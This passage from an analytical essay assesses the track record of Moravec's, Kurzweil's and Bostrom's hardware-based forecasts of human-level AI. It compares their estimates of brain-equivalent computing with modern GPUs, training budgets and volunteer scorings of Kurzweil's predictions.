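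Low-precision arithmetic seems fair for this purpose. Moravec based his estimate on programs that find edges in pictures, where each pixel is a small whole number, and developers now routinely train neural networks with 16-bit arithmetic.

Treating an instruction as equal to a FLOP is harder to defend. Moravec counted all of a program's instructions, including those that move data or choose the next step, while a graphics card's specifications count only arithmetic. He also warned that a universal computer may use ten or more times the resources of a machine specialized for one task. He wrote that Deep Blue's chess chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, but that its general-purpose power was only about 1,000 MIPS. A graphics card falls somewhere between a specialized machine and a general-purpose one. If we divide the RTX 5080's 16-bit speed by ten to allow for this, the card falls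 short of the 1998 forecast by a factor of about 4.4. At Epoch AI's doubling times of 1.7 and 2.46 years, the gap would close between late 2028 and 2030, right at Moravec's deadline. Ordinary processors are much further behind. The leading Intel chip of 2021 had a peak of 89,600 MIPS, about a thousandth of the 100 million he forecast.

Price trends alone had suggested that the slowdown after 2004 would delay Moravec's date to between 2029 and 2037. Those trends leave out a large one-time gain from graphics chips and shorter numbers. Growth from his starting point of 500 MIPS in 1998 to 10¹⁴ operations per second in 2018 is a doubling every 14 months. Reaching the same level in 2025 with 32-bit numbers is a doubling every 18 months, the rate that best fitted his published date.

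Memory has not kept up with processing speed. Moravec estimated that the brain has 100 million megabytes of memory, one for each MIPS, while the RTX 5080 graphics card has 16,000 megabytes. He observed that computers with too little memory for their speed seem fast but can run only small programs. This is true of modern graphics cards. Even GPT-3's weights, at two bytes each, would fill more than 20 RTX 5080s.

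Kurzweil's forecast fails on any of these measures. His formula required $1,000 to buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second in 2026, roughly 500 times the 16-bit speed of the RTX 5080. His brain estimate of 2 × 10¹⁶ is about 90 times that speed, and still 22 times the card's 4-bit speed of about 9 × 10¹⁴. The conclusion would be the same if a buyer in 2026 got twice as much for the money. An appendix to Epoch AI's GATE model lists an H100 at about $40,000, so matching Kurzweil's brain estimate would take 20 of them and cost about $800,000. At Epoch AI's doubling times, $1,000 will buy that much computing power between 2036 and 2041.

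Kurzweil's supercomputer date was closer. The fastest machine of 2010 had an eighth of the required speed, and China's Tianhe-2 reached it in 2013. Bostrom did better by assuming no acceleration and giving a range. IBM's Summit passed 10¹⁷ in June 2018, early enough to meet even his later prediction that supercomputers would do so before 2019.

### What Moravec predicted in 1988

Some readers think Moravec's most important forecast has already failed. Yudkowsky's essay opens with an imaginary Moravec announcing in 1988 that "in 2010 or thereabouts, we shall achieve strong AI". Yudkowsky took the year from *Mind Children*'s date for the $10 million supercomputer and assumed that AI should appear as soon as the largest computer matches a brain.

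Paul Christiano called this a misreading. He thought the book implied major effects from AI somewhere between 2010 and 2030, with wide error bars. Others found a section headed "Human equivalence in 40 years", which points to 2028. They disagreed about whether the heading refers to intelligent machines or only to the power of a personal computer. One also found a passage predicting that machines would surpass people in every important way within 50 years.

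The evidence is against Yudkowsky's date. In his sentence about 2010, Moravec projected the price of a computer if a trend continued. He later recalled that by the mid-1980s even a supercomputer for AI seemed unlikely, and that he had turned to cheaper machines. In his 1998 preface, he gave the book's forecast for humanlike performance as forty years. The passages about intelligence point to a date between 2028 and 2038, so Christiano's range also starts too early.

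Moravec's earlier article, from 1978, does give the date of 2010 that Yudkowsky attributes to him, but Moravec got it from an analogy with evolution. Evolution took about 300 million years for each step from the first neurons to worms, then to simple vertebrates, then to people. Technology seemed to be taking 30 years per step, with electronic switches by 1920, computers by 1950 and, Moravec thought, semi-intelligent machines by 1980. Another 30 years led to 2010. He didn't use any estimate of computing power, so his clearest failed date for intelligent machines is not evidence against compute-based forecasting.

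A hardware forecast in the same article held up better. In 1978 Moravec thought 10,000 supercomputers, costing $100 billion in total, could match a person if they had the right program. He expected the price to fall to $10 million by the 21st century. At the time, he estimated the brain's power at a million times that of a PDP-10, or about 10¹² instructions per second. IBM's ASCI White of 2000 cost $110 million and had a peak speed of 1.2 × 10¹³ operations per second, or about 1.1 × 10¹² for every $10 million, which is very close to his forecast. He was too optimistic in expecting such a machine to cost only a year's salary within 20 years.

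Yudkowsky's reading still raises the fair question of why, if AI lacked only computing power, a laboratory with a brain-scale supercomputer in 2010 would not have built it first. Part of the answer is that a machine able to run a mind may be far too small to train one. A computer performing 10¹³ FLOP/s does about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a year, a thousandth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The best methods of 2020 would not have made that machine intelligent in 2010. This helps defend Moravec against the objection that AI did not arrive in 2010, but it also shows that a forecast is weak if it leaves out training.

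Epoch AI makes Moravec's forecast look more accurate than it was by crediting his 1976 essay with predicting human-grade machine vision by 2016. The essay doesn't give that date. Moravec reported that the price of computing fell tenfold every five years, and at that rate a millionfold gap would have closed by 2006. He himself expected sufficient hardware by 1986, but even in 2004, at the price Virginia Tech paid, $1 million bought less than twice the trillion operations per second he had said were needed.

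### The robots that did not arrive

Moravec's worst forecasts were about robots. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) expected a thousandfold increase in computing power over the next decade to make machines with reptile-like senses and movement possible. The increase came on schedule, but the machines did not follow. By his count, the computing power available to a typical AI program rose from 1 MIPS in 1990 to 500 MIPS in 1998, and was still doubling every year. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, he predicted that the first generation of general-purpose robots would arrive between 2000 and 2010. He later predicted that by 2010 robots as big as people would vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. No such robot was on sale in 2010.

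Two of Moravec's smaller predictions came closer. He had hoped for factory vehicles that could navigate unmapped areas by about 2000, but his company was still building them in 2004. He also expected small household vacuum robots by 2005. The Roomba went on sale in 2002, but it had no map and moved around a room by bumping into things, whereas Moravec had predicted machines with spatial awareness. The mouse-like generation of robots, which was supposed to learn chores on the job, did not arrive by 2020 as he had forecast. He predicted the monkey-like generation for 2030 and the human-like one for 2040.

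A shortage of computing power can't explain these failures. Moravec assigned the lizard-like robot 5,000 MIPS. If an instruction counts as one FLOP, a $999 graphics card had 20,000 times that much in 2018. Either he greatly underestimated the computation that animals use to move and see, or robots lacked something else, likely good hands and training data. Language models could learn from an enormous written record, but no comparable record exists of how it feels to pick up a cup. When Gwern was preparing questions for Moravec, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro suggested asking whether he had underestimated how far text, images and video from the internet would substitute for physical experience, but in robotics they have so far been a poor substitute.

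Driverless taxis are the best counterexample, since they perceive a changing world and act in it. But they are specialized vehicles that drive on mapped streets, so they are closer to a very good version of 1980s robots than to Moravec's universal machine.

Moravec was right, however, that reasoning would be easier for machines than physical skill. In 1998 he compared human abilities to a landscape that rising computer power slowly floods. Arithmetic and memorization were lowlands already under water, and chess and theorem proving were foothills. He put locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks and expected the water to cover them within half a century. Computers did learn to prove theorems long before they could do housework. Social interaction did not fit this ranking, because programs learned to converse on almost any subject while robots still struggled with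 ordinary physical tasks.

Hans Moravec's four generations of robots implied that reasoning would arrive last, built on animal skills. Instead, developers built machines that reason before they had built a robot with the skills of a lizard. This also counts against his view that robotics was the practical route to intelligence.

### Scoring Kurzweil's other predictions

Kurzweil's 1999 book made many predictions for 2009 and 2019, and Stuart Armstrong organized volunteers to score both sets. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, he divided the 2009 predictions into 172 statements, which nine assessors rated on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. They rated 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through a volunteering website, was harsher, rating 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. Kurzweil himself had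 counted 102 of 108 predictions as correct, or 127 of 147 on another count.

For 2019 Armstrong used 105 statements and 34 assessors. The instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* told them to judge accuracy only, however trivial or specific a prediction was, and to ignore the effects of the pandemic. The results were much worse, as Slashdot reported:

| Rating | Share of ratings for 2019 |
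|---|---|
| True | 12% |
| Weakly true | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 10% |
| Weakly false | 15% |
| False | 52% |

Many of Kurzweil's wrong forecasts were about virtual reality. He expected phone calls with three-dimensional images so lifelike that people could not tell whether someone was in the room, and a convincing artificial sense of touch.

These percentages are hard to interpret. Armstrong called even 30% much better than chance, but nobody knows what chance would be for statements like these. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be conventional. The second prediction was almost certain to come true, yet it counts as much as the first. Many of the statements also depend on each other, so a single mistake about computer prices can make a dozen of them false. Different ways of dividing the predictions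 into separate statements, and looser readings of words such as "common", may account for part of the gap between Kurzweil's score and the volunteers'.

A commenter on the 2009 results thought Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but done much better on software. In 2020, carbon nanotube chips were still nowhere in sight, but speech recognition and translation apps had become ordinary. Critics such as Lanier had expected the reverse, since they doubted the software forecasts and largely accepted the hardware ones.

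Readers of the 2019 results suggested that Kurzweil might be right about what would happen but ten years early, or that everything takes twice as long as he thinks. The second suggestion fits hardware better. In 1999 he predicted that a $1,000 computer would match the brain in 20 years, and at recent rates it will take about 40 years in total.

### What had come due by 2010

Around 2010, when few AI researchers took the method seriously, critics could point to several forecasts that had failed. Moravec's ten-year crash program and his "truly smart machines" had both missed their dates. A version from the late 1970s, which predicted that multimillion-dollar computers would reach human competence within 20 years, had failed around 2000. *Mind Children* had promised a general-purpose household robot within ten years, and none existed 22 years later. The supercomputer Kurzweil predicted was late,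 and the volunteers later found that about half of his predictions for 2009 were wrong.

The $10 million machine Moravec forecast, however, had arrived on time, as had the computing power in Bostrom's lower estimate. None of the dates that *Mind Children* or the later forecasts gave for human-level AI had yet arrived. The record in 2010 therefore justified doubts about household robots, crash programs and Kurzweil's accelerating curve, but it did not test whether AI would follow once brain-scale computing power became cheap.

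### Can a forecast with a software delay be wrong?

Critics can object that a forecaster who allows time for software never has to admit an error. If AI does not appear when the hardware does, the forecaster can say that programmers need a few more years. If it still does not appear, the forecaster can say that the brain must need more computation than anyone thought. Moravec's estimates of the brain's computing power invite this objection because they rose as computers improved, from about 10¹² operations per second in the 1970s to 10¹³ in 1988 and 10¹⁴ in 1998.

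Yudkowsky objected that the computing power AI needs depends on how well people understand how to build it, and his objection applies here too. He illustrates it with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were true, nobody could use it to predict when the world will end without knowing today's minimum.

This is a strong argument against deriving a date from hardware alone. The forecasts could still be proved wrong, however, because they limited how long the delay could last. Kurzweil gave the software until 2029, so his forecast will have failed if no machine has passed a serious Turing test by 2030. Bostrom allowed up to ten years for researchers to get access to brain-scale hardware. On his lower estimate of the computing power required, that period ended in 2015, ten years after Blue Gene/L passed 10¹⁴. Human-level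 AI had not arrived by then, so the lower estimate and the ten-year limit cannot both be right. On his upper estimate, the ten years end in 2028.

Moravec's increases are also less suspicious than they look. He explained each change of method, and the largest one, from counting neurons to measuring volume, made his forecast harder to meet. He still predicted that the hardware would arrive before 2030, and it did. The suspicion is justified for the robot-skills test in *Rise of the Robots*, because he set no deadline and could always ask for more time.

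McCarthy wrote in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* that the computers of 1976 could achieve human-level intelligence if programmed well enough. No one has written such a program in the fifty years since, but this does not disprove his claim, because someone still might. Moravec's claim that AI needed vastly more power, however, could have been refuted at any time by a single program with human-level intelligence running on an old PDP-10.

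### Were they right by accident?

AI became powerful at about the time $1,000 first bought Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations per second. But this happened in data centers that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and through neural networks, which Moravec admits he had not taken seriously. GPT-5.5 Pro also suggested that Gwern consider which part of the forecast was genuinely right and which was "accidentally right".

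The argument that Moravec's date held up by accident is that he made two large errors that offset each other. He expected manufacturers to train programs centrally and copy them, but he underestimated both the computation that training would take and the money companies would spend on it. The factory computer he imagined was only 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's processor. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, it would need about 160 years to do the computation that xAI used to train Grok 4. He expected the computer to cost about $1 million, far less than companies proved willing to pay.

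Without bigger training budgets, developers would have had far less computing power to train with. The computing power a dollar could buy rose only about 36-fold from AlexNet in 2012 to Grok 4 in 2025. A developer who kept to AlexNet's budget could have afforded about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by 2025, roughly what OpenAI used in 2018 to train GPT-1, which could barely write a coherent paragraph.

The defense is that none of this spending would have worked if computing had stayed expensive. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100 chips, with a combined peak speed of about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. At the price per FLOP/s that Virginia Tech paid in 2004, then a record low, that much speed would have cost nearly $10 trillion. The comparison favors the newer chips because their speed is for 16-bit arithmetic, but no plausible correction would bring the old price down to what a company could afford.

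Cheap machines also mattered in the way Moravec had described. He argued that researchers need fast computers of their own to discover, by trial and error, what the program should be. AlexNet, the 2012 network that persuaded much of the field, was trained on two gaming cards that had sold for about $1,000 in total. Together the cards had about a thirtieth of the speed Moravec thought a mind required.

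The $1,000 threshold looks accidental. Moravec chose it because a machine with human abilities would have to cost less than a person. That reasoning suits a robot, which needs its own processor and does one job at a time. A language model runs on expensive chips that many customers share, and a company can spread the cost of training over all those customers. Moravec knew that trained programs could be copied, but he did not foresee that copying would make AI worth paying for long before each copy could run on its own cheap computer.
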